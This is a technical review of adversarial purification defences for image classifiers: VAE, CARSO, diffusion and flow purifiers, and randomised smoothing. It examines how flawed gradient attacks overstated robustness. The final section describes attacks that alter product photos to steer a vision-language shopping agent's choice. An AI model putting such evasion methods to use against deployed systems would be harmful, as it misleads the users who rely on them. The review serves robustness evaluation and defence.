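In *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoid adversarial training. They train a VAE together with a classifier that reads the VAE's code instead of its reconstructed image. At test time, they adjust the input to raise its ELBO, with the decoder helping to guide the adjustment, and then classify the new code.

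Their theory explains when such an adjustment could work. Let E be the encoder and D the decoder. It has three conditions:

- A person would give the correct label to the clean image x and to every image within distance τ of it.
- For every code z, the classifier's label h(z) matches the label a person would give to the decoded image D(z). Yang and colleagues call this semantic consistency.
- The reconstruction error on the clean image, κ = ‖x − D(E(x))‖, is no more than τ.

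Under these conditions, some purifier can correct every attack of size up to (τ − κ)/2. The proof only needs to add up distances. Suppose the attacker moves the image by at most (τ − κ)/2, and the purifier then moves it by at most the same amount, to a point where the reconstruction error is no more than κ. The distance from x to the decoded image is then at most

(τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 + κ = τ

A person would still label the decoded image correctly, so by the second condition h gives the right label too. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues take 85/255 as an ℓ∞ change that people can tolerate. If the worst pixel of a reconstruction were off by 25/255, the theory would cover attacks of up to 30/255.

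The conditions are hard to satisfy or check. In the ℓ∞ norm, κ is the error of the worst pixel, and one slightly misplaced stroke could push it above 85/255. Yang and colleagues do not estimate τ, and they rely on joint training, which encourages semantic consistency but doesn't guarantee it. The theory also shows only that a suitable correction exists, not that raising the ELBO will find one. Its existence is easy to see, because the purifier could undo the attacker's change.

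On colour images, the purifier takes 32 steps, moving each pixel in the direction that raises the ELBO while keeping the total change within 8/255. It does this from 16 random starting points and keeps the best result. The table gives accuracies in per cent for an ℓ∞ attack budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, no adjustment | Clean, adjusted | Classifier-only AutoAttack, adjusted | BPDA, adjusted |
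|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.82 | 85.12 | 63.16 | 57.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.37 | 42.96 | 26.13 | 16.87 |
| CelebA, male or female, 64 × 64 pixels | 97.86 | 95.36 | 90.34 | 73.77 |

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, with only 500 training images in each. Yang and colleagues say the model of the data is poorer because there are so few images per class. Even without an attack, the adjustment lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 29 points.

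One of their controls suggests that the joint VAE training helps. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, they applied the same kind of test-time adjustment to an ordinary autoencoder with a classifier on its code. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.70%, while the VAE version kept 47.43%. The attack can therefore break at least one system of this type.

But that attack is identity BPDA, and Yang and colleagues report no attack that differentiates through the 32 steps. Such an attack would need second derivatives, as with APuDAE and CLIPure, and would also have to handle the random starting points. Yang and colleagues' other adaptive attack, which adds the ELBO to the attacker's objective, was weaker than BPDA.

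The classifier's gradients may mislead an attacker even before purification. With the adjustment switched off, the larger CIFAR-10 network kept 72.10% accuracy under FGSM and 23.84% under 100 steps of PGD, but only 0.04% under AutoAttack. Plain PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for nearly a quarter of the images. The BPDA test uses PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, so it may also miss some.

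An attack that uses only the system's final labels left 71.47% accuracy, but the purifier's random starting points may have weakened the attack. The 57.15% is best read as an upper bound, probably a loose one. The adjustment also gives up the VAE's main practical advantage, speed. Yang and colleagues estimate that classification takes roughly 100 times as long as it would without purification.

Analysis by synthesis, which Schott and colleagues introduced in 2018, also searches at test time but has no separate classifier. They trained one VAE for each MNIST digit. For a new image, the system searches each VAE for the code that best explains the image, then chooses the digit whose VAE gives the highest lower bound on the image's probability. This search replaces the encoder, so an attacker cannot target one. Under ℓ2 attacks, the system was more robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially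 trained MNIST network. However, the search is slow and makes gradients harder to evaluate. Because the method compares how well each VAE explains the whole image, it also suits digits on a blank background much better than photographs, where the background can account for most of the pixels.

### Rebuilding the image from a robust classifier's activations

CARSO, from Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi (2025), in *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, has by far the highest reported scores of any VAE purifier. It starts with a classifier that someone else has already adversarially trained, and classifies an image in four stages:

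1. The classifier processes the image, and the system records the activations of many of its internal layers.
2. A small network compresses these activations. The VAE's decoder receives the result, together with a random code drawn from the prior.
3. The decoder produces eight reconstructions, each from a different random code.
4. The same classifier labels all eight, and the system combines its scores.

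The decoder never receives the image, so a perturbation can affect the reconstructions only through the classifier's activations. Ballarin and colleagues suggest that these activations contain useful information about how the network amplifies perturbations.

CARSO trains its VAE on a mix of clean images and FGSM and PGD examples at two perturbation budgets, with the clean images as targets. It computes the adversarial examples against the classifier, not through the purifier. In this respect it resembles Defense-VAE, although CARSO's classifier is much harder to attack.

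Ballarin and colleagues evaluated CARSO with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which consists of two gradient attacks of 100 steps each, with 20 random draws per step. The table gives accuracies in per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset | Classifier, clean | CARSO, clean | Classifier, attacked | CARSO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
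| CIFAR-10 | 92.16 | 86.86 | 67.73 | 76.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85 | 68.06 | 39.18 | 66.65 |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19 | 56.32 | 31.30 | 53.56 |

Losing five to nine points of clean accuracy would be acceptable for these gains, if they are real. But the pattern across the datasets is strange. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowers the classifier's accuracy by 35 points but CARSO's by only 1.4. On CIFAR-10, an easier task, CARSO loses almost 11 points. Defense-VAE also lost less than two points under a classifier-only attack, but it lost nearly all its accuracy under an end-to-end attack.

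Ballarin and colleagues checked CARSO for gradient masking. Every operation in CARSO is differentiable, and AutoAttack raised none of its automatic warnings. When they increased the attack budget to 0.95, accuracy fell below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1% on CIFAR-100 and to about zero on TinyImageNet. This rules out completely useless gradients, but not weak ones. The evaluation also left out the gradient-free Square Attack.

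### One change to the scoring rule removes the robustness

The most revealing test is in an appendix, where Ballarin and colleagues vary only the last stage, the rule for combining the eight sets of scores. Let l_i^a be the classifier's raw score for class i on reconstruction a. CARSO's rule gives class i a probability proportional to

exp( Σₐ exp(l_i^a) )

The simplest alternative averages the raw scores before converting them into probabilities. Another averages the probabilities, and a third classifies each reconstruction and takes the most common class. None of these changes involves retraining the VAE or the classifier.

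| Rule | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the raw scores | 86.88 | 0.86 | 68.08 | 4.36 |
| Average the probabilities | 86.88 | 0.92 | 68.07 | 4.39 |
| Majority vote | 86.91 | 86.02 | 68.05 | 66.98 |
| CARSO's rule | 86.86 | 76.13 | 68.06 | 66.65 |

Ballarin and colleagues take the first two rows as proof that their rule is central to the robustness. They reject the majority-vote figures as unreliable, because a vote has no useful derivative and over 99% of the gradients were zero or invalid. But on CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 66.98% with the vote and 66.65% with CARSO's rule. If the attack on the vote was broken, such a similar score is weak evidence that the attack on CARSO's rule worked.

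The rule itself also seems unlikely to add so much robustness. If the same wrong class scores higher than the right one on all eight reconstructions, the right class loses under every rule in the table. CARSO's rule can therefore correct a classification only when the reconstructions disagree. An attack that keeps raising the loss after the label changes would probably cause all eight to be misclassified for many images.

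Ballarin and colleagues say their rule makes it hard for an attacker to change the result by targeting only a few reconstructions. They show that lowering the right class's score on one reconstruction has a limited effect, but raising a wrong class's score on one can change the result. Suppose seven reconstructions give the right class a score of 3 and a wrong class 0, while the eighth gives the right class 0 and the wrong class 5.1. The inner sums are about 142 for the right class and 171 for the wrong one, so one confident reconstruction outweighs the other seven. Averaging would have chosen the right class. Ballarin and colleagues argue that normalisation limits this kind of attack, but normalising divides every class's value by the same number, so it can't change which is largest.

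The double exponential could easily make the gradients vanish. If all eight reconstructions score the right class at 3 and the others at 0, the inner sums are about 161 and 8. A wrong class then has a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero. If the scores are averaged instead, a wrong class has a probability of about 3%, and the gradient is large enough to be useful.

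This may not be what happened. AutoAttack's warnings would probably have caught gradients that were exactly zero on most images, and its second loss is designed not to depend on the overall scale of the scores. Smaller gaps between scores would make the gradients tiny but not zero. Still, most of the 75-point difference is more likely due to gradient masking than to a change in the system's true robustness.

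An outsider could easily test this by computing adversarial images against the version that averages scores and submitting them to the version with CARSO's rule. The two versions share every weight, so the images should transfer well if the robustness comes from masking. Ballarin and colleagues do not report such a test. They ran a second gradient attack on CIFAR-10, developed for diffusion purifiers, which left 76.89% accuracy, but masking could also have caused that attack to fail. All the published figures above come from CARSO's designers, so an independent evaluation would be more useful than another of their own.

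A similar transfer attack has exposed a weakness before. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that encodes small patches of an image with a fixed dictionary of patterns, randomly drops most of the strongest matches, and keeps only the signs of those left. A decoder trained together with the classifier then turns this code back into an image-sized input.

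Bakiskan and colleagues' best direct attack on their own defence averaged gradients over 40 random draws and left 61.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They kept testing despite this good result, and built a copy with the same encoder but a decoder trained to reconstruct images. Adversarial examples from the copy cut the original system's accuracy to 39.53%. Without the random dropping, accuracy was 76.61% under the direct attack and 34.68% under the transferred one, an even larger gap.

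CARSO's classifier accounts for most of the system's 76.13% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, since it keeps 67.73% on its own. Ballarin and colleagues also say that using an adversarially trained classifier helps the complete system considerably. But the classifier's robustness does not automatically carry over to the system, whose accuracy drops to 0.86% with averaged scores. A likely reason is that small changes in the activations make the decoder generate a different object, which a robust classifier then labels as that object. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem when they put HGD in front of robust classifiers.

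### Keeping the coarse features and replacing the rest

Some generators have many latent codes, arranged from coarse to fine. In a model of faces, an early code might control the pose and the shape of the head, and a late one the texture of the skin. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, use such models as purifiers without retraining them. They encode the image to get codes z_i^e, draw random codes z_i^s from the prior, and mix them:

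z_i = (1 − α_i) · z_i^e + α_i · z_i^s

A small α_i keeps the image's own code at level i, and a large one mostly replaces it. The simplest setting raises α steadily from the coarse levels to the fine ones. The decoder then generates an image with roughly the original's overall structure but partly new details.

Serez and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker two conflicting requirements. The perturbation has to change the coarse codes, which control large features of the image, to change the label. But the pixel budget allows only changes too small to see.

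This argument is flawed because changing a coarse code may not require a large change to the input, even though it makes a large change to the decoded image. The encoder is also a neural network, and Kos and colleagues found that small input changes can move a VAE's code a long way. The fine codes were also not fully replaced on two of the three tasks. Serez and colleagues had to cap α at 0.7 on those tasks to protect clean accuracy, so every level kept at least 30% of the original code.

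The experiments covered one hierarchical VAE, with 24 levels of latent code, and two generators from the StyleGAN family, with separately trained encoders. The tasks were telling male from female faces, recognising 100 people, and sorting cars into four types. The attacks were DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, all under ℓ2 budgets. The attacker had access to the full system and averaged gradients over up to 32 draws where memory allowed.

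ND-VAE, a VAE trained specifically as a purifier, generally did best at recognising people and classifying cars, with the pre-trained models close behind. It learns from FGSM examples computed in advance, much as Defense-VAE does. On the male-or-female task, all the purifiers performed similarly. An adversarially trained classifier did much better than the purifiers on that task under the first two attacks but failed under AutoAttack.

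These comparisons used only 100 images per task. An attack success rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Serez and colleagues show their results as curves and do not report the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark. Their experiment is evidence that pre-trained hierarchical models can match purpose-built VAE purifiers with almost no further training, but not that either type is robust by the standards of adversarial training.

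### Against the best adversarially trained classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for its ℓ∞ rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under this attack and budget, the best scores that Ballarin and colleagues quote for adversarial training alone are 73.71% on CIFAR-10, from 2024, and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, from 2023. Newer classifiers may have scored higher.

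| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Attack behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained autoencoder (Li and colleagues) | 43.6 | not tested | PGD through the system, 10 steps |
| Test-time adjustment (Yang and colleagues) | 57.15 | 16.87 | BPDA with the identity |
| CARSO, averaged scores | 0.86 | 4.36 | AutoAttack for randomised defences |
| CARSO, its own rule | 76.13 | 66.65 | AutoAttack for randomised defences |
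| Best adversarially trained classifier quoted | 73.71 | 42.67 | Standard AutoAttack |

Only CARSO with its own scoring rule beats the adversarially trained classifiers, and the results for the other rules make that result hard to trust. The 2019 autoencoder is at a disadvantage because its classifier is older and smaller, but it also lost to an adversarially trained version of that same classifier.

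The attacks in the last column also differ in strength. An adversarially trained classifier is usually deterministic and has ordinary gradients, so AutoAttack is a fairly good test of it. The purifiers add random draws, optimisation steps or steep scoring rules, so an attack on them can fail in more ways.

### Proving a minimum distance

Randomised smoothing avoids the question of whether the attacker's gradients are any good. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the label can't change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input. If the most common class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, this distance is

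R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. People often use the safe value p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64, a little more than the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The guarantee holds because the noise distributions around two nearby images overlap. If the right label has probability p_A when noise is added to x, it has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) when noise is added to any image at distance r. This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, which may change sharply with its input, be randomised or be impossible to differentiate. The attacker may know everything about it except the fresh noise.

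An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, which makes p_A small. In 2020, Salman and colleagues therefore put a trained denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, and the guarantee applies to the whole system. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that an existing diffusion model, trained to generate images, could serve as the denoiser. With a strong existing classifier, their system had a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, meaning that it labelled 71% of the images correctly and could guarantee those labels to that distance.

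In this method, a denoiser only has to recover the image from typical Gaussian noise, which is what denoising training teaches it to do. Its worst-case behaviour on a single carefully chosen input no longer matters, because the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy inputs but can't choose the noise.

Neither system used a VAE, but the theorem would also hold for one, even if it samples its latent code. A denoising VAE trained on Gaussian noise of the right strength would be a natural choice. Defense-VAE would not be, because it was trained to remove stored attacks rather than Gaussian noise.

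The difficulty would be a VAE's blurry reconstructions, which could shrink the guaranteed distance. Suppose σ = 0.25 and a sharp denoiser gives an image the right label on 95% of its noisy copies, so the guaranteed distance is 0.41. If a VAE's blur lowers the 95% to 75%, the distance shrinks to 0.17. On CIFAR-10, where VAE purifiers already misclassify many clean images, a large share of images would get no useful guarantee.

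With smoothing, the defender has to estimate p_A by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the guaranteed distance is only about 3.8σ even if every copy gets the same label. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so covering every such change would require a σ of at least 0.46, which is enough noise to hide much of the image. A stronger attack can't lower the certified scores, but they are therefore not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ scores above.

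## Do diffusion and flow purifiers avoid the problem?

Diffusion purifiers do better than VAEs, but they don't avoid the problem. DiffPure, the best known of them, keeps about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under end-to-end attacks, while Defense-VAE keeps less than 1%. DiffPure's designers originally measured about 71%, using gradients that later turned out to be poor. A flow purifier that uses no random noise fails almost as completely as Defense-VAE.

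### Add noise, then remove it in steps

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths and can generate an image from pure noise by removing a little at a time. DiffPure first shrinks the input x slightly and adds noise,

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

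where n is standard Gaussian noise and α falls as the chosen time t\* grows. It then runs the denoising network step by step from t\* back to zero, with a little fresh noise at each step, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier. The designer has to choose a t\* large enough to drown the perturbation but small enough to leave the object recognisable.

A VAE compresses the image into a small code in a single pass, whereas DiffPure works at full image size throughout and so blurs it much less. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 90% with DiffPure, compared with 67% for Defense-VAE in the test by Matsumura and colleagues, although the classifiers differ. DiffPure also draws new noise at every step, while a VAE draws one code at most. But one purification can take 100 or more runs of a large network, and ordinary back-propagation keeps the intermediate results of every run in memory.

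Nie and colleagues give two theorems to support the method, but neither shows that the perturbation disappears. The first proves that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images steadily more alike, but it doesn't establish how alike they are at t\*. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is 100 of the model's 1,000 noise levels, equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is about ten standard deviations of the noise along the perturbation's direction. Anyone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could therefore almost always tell whether the noisy image contained it.

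The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound equals the size of the perturbation at t\* = 0, when DiffPure does nothing, and rises with t\*. It therefore limits the harm purification can do, but is not evidence that purification repairs the image.

### From 71% to 47%

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to attack DiffPure end to end without running out of memory. This method computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the purification process, reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact only if the numerical solver makes no errors. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

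Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used ordinary back-propagation through a process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. They attacked with PGD and averaged over random draws. Accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter process. Accuracy also depended on the attack, at 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD.

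They found an even larger drop for the purifier from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It purifies the image several times and, during denoising, guides the result towards the input so that less of the picture is lost. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under the new attack. Accuracy under the new attack was 38.44% without guidance and 6.88% when guidance used a different similarity measure. It is not surprising that guidance lowered accuracy, because it pulls the output back towards an image that contains the perturbation. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74% and 76%, so an evaluator who relied on BPDA would have seen no harm from guidance.

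Diffusion purifiers can weaken a robust classifier, just as Zhou and colleagues found with older purifiers. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69.03% accuracy on its own, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier, and 52.97% when the purifier used more noise.

Lee and Kim propose their own purifier, which uses eight rounds, gentle at first and stronger at the end, and combines the results of ten such runs. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, compared with 66.01% for adversarial training with the same classifier architecture. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255 it did slightly better than adversarial training, with 42.15% against 39.11%, but that attack had only 20 steps. The later studies with exact gradients didn't include this purifier.

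Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, suspected that the gradient shrank as it was backpropagated through thousands of network layers. They added a second loss at intermediate steps, which pushes each partly denoised image away from the image that had the same noise level while noise was being added. They reported 46.88% for DiffPure, almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure.

### Steering the purifier

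The usual argument for diffusion purifiers is that each denoising step returns an image typical of natural images at that noise level. The final output should then be a natural image whatever the input was, and an attacker could only hope that the adversarial perturbation survives purification.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reject the argument that these purifiers produce natural images. It holds only if the network correctly estimates the direction in which images become more probable, but a trained network makes errors. The end-to-end gradient passes through every run of that network, so an attacker who follows it searches for inputs on which the errors add up to an image of the wrong class, and the purifier itself produces the adversarial image.

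They state this as a theorem. They treat the network's parameters as functions of the input x, and show that an attacker who changes x to make misclassification more likely is in effect optimising those parameters. This wording overstates the result, because the real weights never change and the proof just applies the chain rule to an average over random purifications. The proof does not show how far an attacker can steer the output within a given budget, so the support for their claim has to come from experiments.

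If correct gradients already steer the purifier, an attack should not need a special loss. Results from Kassis and colleagues fit this well. When they ran DiffAttack's extra loss with corrected gradients, DiffPure kept exactly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as under a plain attack. In a test on ImageNet, the extra loss made the attack worse, with accuracy at 42.2% compared with 32.8% under the plain attack.

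The argument applies more strongly to a VAE. Its decoder also tends to produce plausible images, but an attacker can manipulate the latent code it decodes, as Kos and colleagues did when they turned one digit into another. A diffusion purifier at least makes the attacker's search noisy and computationally demanding.

### Mistakes in the backward pass

Kassis and colleagues also went through the code of earlier attacks and found faults that made purifiers look stronger than they are:

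- Some attacks averaged over too few random draws, so their gradients were mostly noise.
- Rounding made the backward pass run the network at slightly different times from the forward pass.
- Some code drew new noise on the way back instead of reusing the noise from the way forward, which matters for guided purifiers.
- Gradients through the guidance were missing. Guidance is often itself a gradient, so this is the same omission of second derivatives that produced CLIPure's 91.1%.

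The last fault had the largest effect. The purifier MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance gradients has no gradient to use. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. When the attack included the missing gradients, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified 25.78% of attacked images correctly, and only 2.73% were classified correctly all 128 times.

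### One purification or ten?

When a purifier is random, the classifier may label the same adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy depends on how many runs the evaluator makes and how they combine the results. With corrected gradients, ten attack steps and a single purification at the end, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48.05% for DiffPure, no lower than Lee and Kim's figure. When they used up to 100 steps and purified each attacked image ten times, the majority vote was correct for 39.45% of images, and all ten runs were correct for 17.19%.

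The 17.19% is the relevant figure if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, as a spammer can. But part of that drop occurs even without adversarial perturbations. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) applied the same strict count to clean images. DiffPure got 90.0% of them right on an average run, but only 73.7% right on all ten runs.

Correct gradients still matter when the counting rule stays the same. The paper that introduced DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, reported 36.91% under the ten-run rule for a standard PGD attack with full gradients.

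Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that smoothly changes broad areas of the image and limits a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 3.13% or less, even with majority voting, and an adversarially trained classifier's to 0.78%. Because both defences failed, the result tells us more about the limits of the standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets than about which kind of defence is better.

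### Exact gradients

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (May 2026), Du, Hill and Cai compute exact gradients by checkpointing. The attack saves the image after each purification step but discards the network's internal results. It then works backwards through the steps, reloading one saved image at a time, rerunning that step and applying the chain rule. The graphics card needs to hold the internal results of only one step at a time, but each step has to be run twice.

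The attacks ran for 100 steps, with 20 random draws per step, on 510 CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier's scores were then averaged over 50 new purifications. DiffPure's accuracy was 42.75% under APGD and 41.76% under PGD. On the same images, its accuracy was 50.59% under an attack through a shortened process and 86.08% under identity BPDA.

Du and colleagues also found that one published result had exaggerated DiffPure's weakness, whereas other evaluation mistakes had hidden it. When they purified each of DiffAttack's adversarial images 50 times, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the published 46.88%. They explain that stopping at the first random misclassification makes an attack look more successful than it is.

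The table collects the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others.

| Study | Gradient through the purifier | How the result is counted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | One purification | 46.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.5 |
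| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All 10 correct | 17.2 |
| Collaert and colleagues | Shorter process | Average of 10 | 40.6 |
| Collaert and colleagues | Shorter process | All 10 correct | 17.7 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Averaged scores of 50 | 42.8 |

Three groups using different code thus measured DiffPure's average or majority accuracy at between 39% and 43%. Their agreement makes a hidden fault less likely, though a better attack could still lower the figure. This is substantial robustness for an unmodified classifier, and far more than any deterministic VAE purifier has achieved on CIFAR-10 under a sound end-to-end attack, but it is more than 20 points below adversarial training with the same architecture.

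On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% with two classifiers, using only 100 images. The attack took 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, and a full experiment took nine days on their hardware. The defence also needs a lot of computation, since 50 purifications of 100 steps each require 5,000 runs of the denoising network to classify one image.

Much of the surviving accuracy seems to come from the purifier's randomness. Hoang and colleagues quote results by Liu and others for an attacker who knows the purifier's random numbers in advance. Against this attacker, accuracy was 16.8% for a diffusion purifier that adds noise at every step and 5.0% for one that adds it only at the start. A defender may legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, but these results are evidence against the idea that the purifier returns every input to the nearest natural image.

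A different kind of purifier, built on an energy-based model, lost most of its accuracy when attacked with exact gradients. The model gives each image a score for how unlikely it is, and the purifier moves the image towards lower scores in 1,500 small, noisy steps. The purifier's designers had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother activation functions, so that second derivatives would be informative, and measured 49.80% accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients.

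### A purifier without blur

Collaert and colleagues replaced diffusion with flow matching. Given pairs of a starting image x₀ and a target x₁, a network v learns the velocity that carries one to the other along a straight line, by minimising

‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖², with xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

In their deterministic version, x₀ is an adversarial image computed against the classifier and x₁ is the clean original. This version is trained the same way as Defense-VAE but uses a much better image model, so it tests whether the narrow code was the VAE's real weakness.

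Good reconstructions fixed the loss of clean accuracy but did not make the defence robust end to end. On CIFAR-10, the version trained on PGD examples had 96.00% clean accuracy, slightly above the classifier alone, and 92.23% accuracy under a PGD attack on the classifier only. Its accuracy fell to 1.17% under DiffHammer with gradients through the purifier.

A second version adds Gaussian noise to the input and more noise during purification, as DiffPure does. It averaged 43.12% under DiffHammer, 2.5 points above DiffPure. The standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points for each. On CIFAR-100, both scored about 16%. The attack appears to have used a shortened purification process here too, so exact gradients might lower these figures.

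Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers they tested is practical against an attacker with full knowledge. They suggest researchers should give more weight to attackers who don't know about the purifier, which they consider more realistic. That may be right for some deployments, but it doesn't change their finding about fully informed attackers.

### A deterministic search

PurSAMERE, which Hoang and colleagues published in February 2026, avoids relying on randomness. It searches near the input for an image that a denoiser would leave almost unchanged after adding noise. At each noise level σ it lowers

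R(x; σ) = E[ ‖n + σ·s(x + σ·n; σ)‖² ]

where s is a network's estimate of the gradient of the log density and n is Gaussian noise. For small σ, a low R favours peaks of the density over saddle points. Each step also looks for the worst nearby value of R and reduces that, which steers the search away from narrow dips that may be errors in the network. The noise samples are fixed, and the attacker knows them.

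At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PurSAMERE kept 69.08% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA. On 1,000 images it kept 67.9% under 200 steps, with a clean accuracy of 84.6%. These would be the best figures for any purifier in this section if they held up.

Both attacks used the identity function in the backward pass. Hoang and colleagues say that the projections and iterative search make the purifier hard to differentiate, and they regard many BPDA steps as a strong substitute. But more steps can't correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction, so the small change between 20 and 200 steps is weak evidence of robustness. For the energy-based purifier, which also follows the gradients of a learned function, the same approximation overstated accuracy by more than 40 points.

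An exact attack on PurSAMERE looks feasible, because the purifier takes 232 steps, far fewer than the 1,500 that Du and colleagues differentiated through. The attack would need second derivatives and would be slow, since purification alone takes 1,856 forward and backward passes through the network for each image. Until someone runs it, 67.9% is a weakly tested upper bound.

### Purifiers for agents that read screens

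The most recent test is on AI agents that look at a web page and act on it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues showed an open vision-language model a shop page with five products and asked it to pick one. The attacker may change the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. Each pixel value may change by up to 64/255, which is enough for people to see.

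The main purifier, DC-4, denoises in four steps and uses more noise where the model's attention is strongest. DC-4+ uses more noise elsewhere too. The end-to-end attack on the diffusion purifiers used exact gradients through every denoising step. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of the purifier | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|
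| DC-4 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4+ | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |

Lin and colleagues call the end-to-end figures for diffusion purifiers upper bounds, and their own checks support this. When they tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, so the original attack had not converged. With DC-4, accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95%. The starting accuracies are far higher than those in the table, where each page's score is its worst result across several perturbations, so the check presumably covered only one of them.

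They also raised the budget to 128/255 on ten pages, and accuracy fell to 30% with DC-4 and 35% with the fixed level, so the gradients are clearly of some use. Accuracy needn't fall to the 20% expected from guessing, because the photo of the right product stays intact.

They report neither check for DC-4+, so its 80.8%, the highest figure in the table, is also the least certain. It also isn't comparable to DiffPure's 42%, because making the agent choose one particular product is harder for an attacker than causing any wrong label.

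DC-4 takes about one second to purify a page on a data-centre graphics card, and the agent combines four purifications for each decision. The original version, with 200 denoising steps, takes 46 seconds per purification and was about as accurate against attackers unaware of the purifier. Fewer steps also reduce the computation the attack needs, because the attacker has to differentiate through only four network runs.
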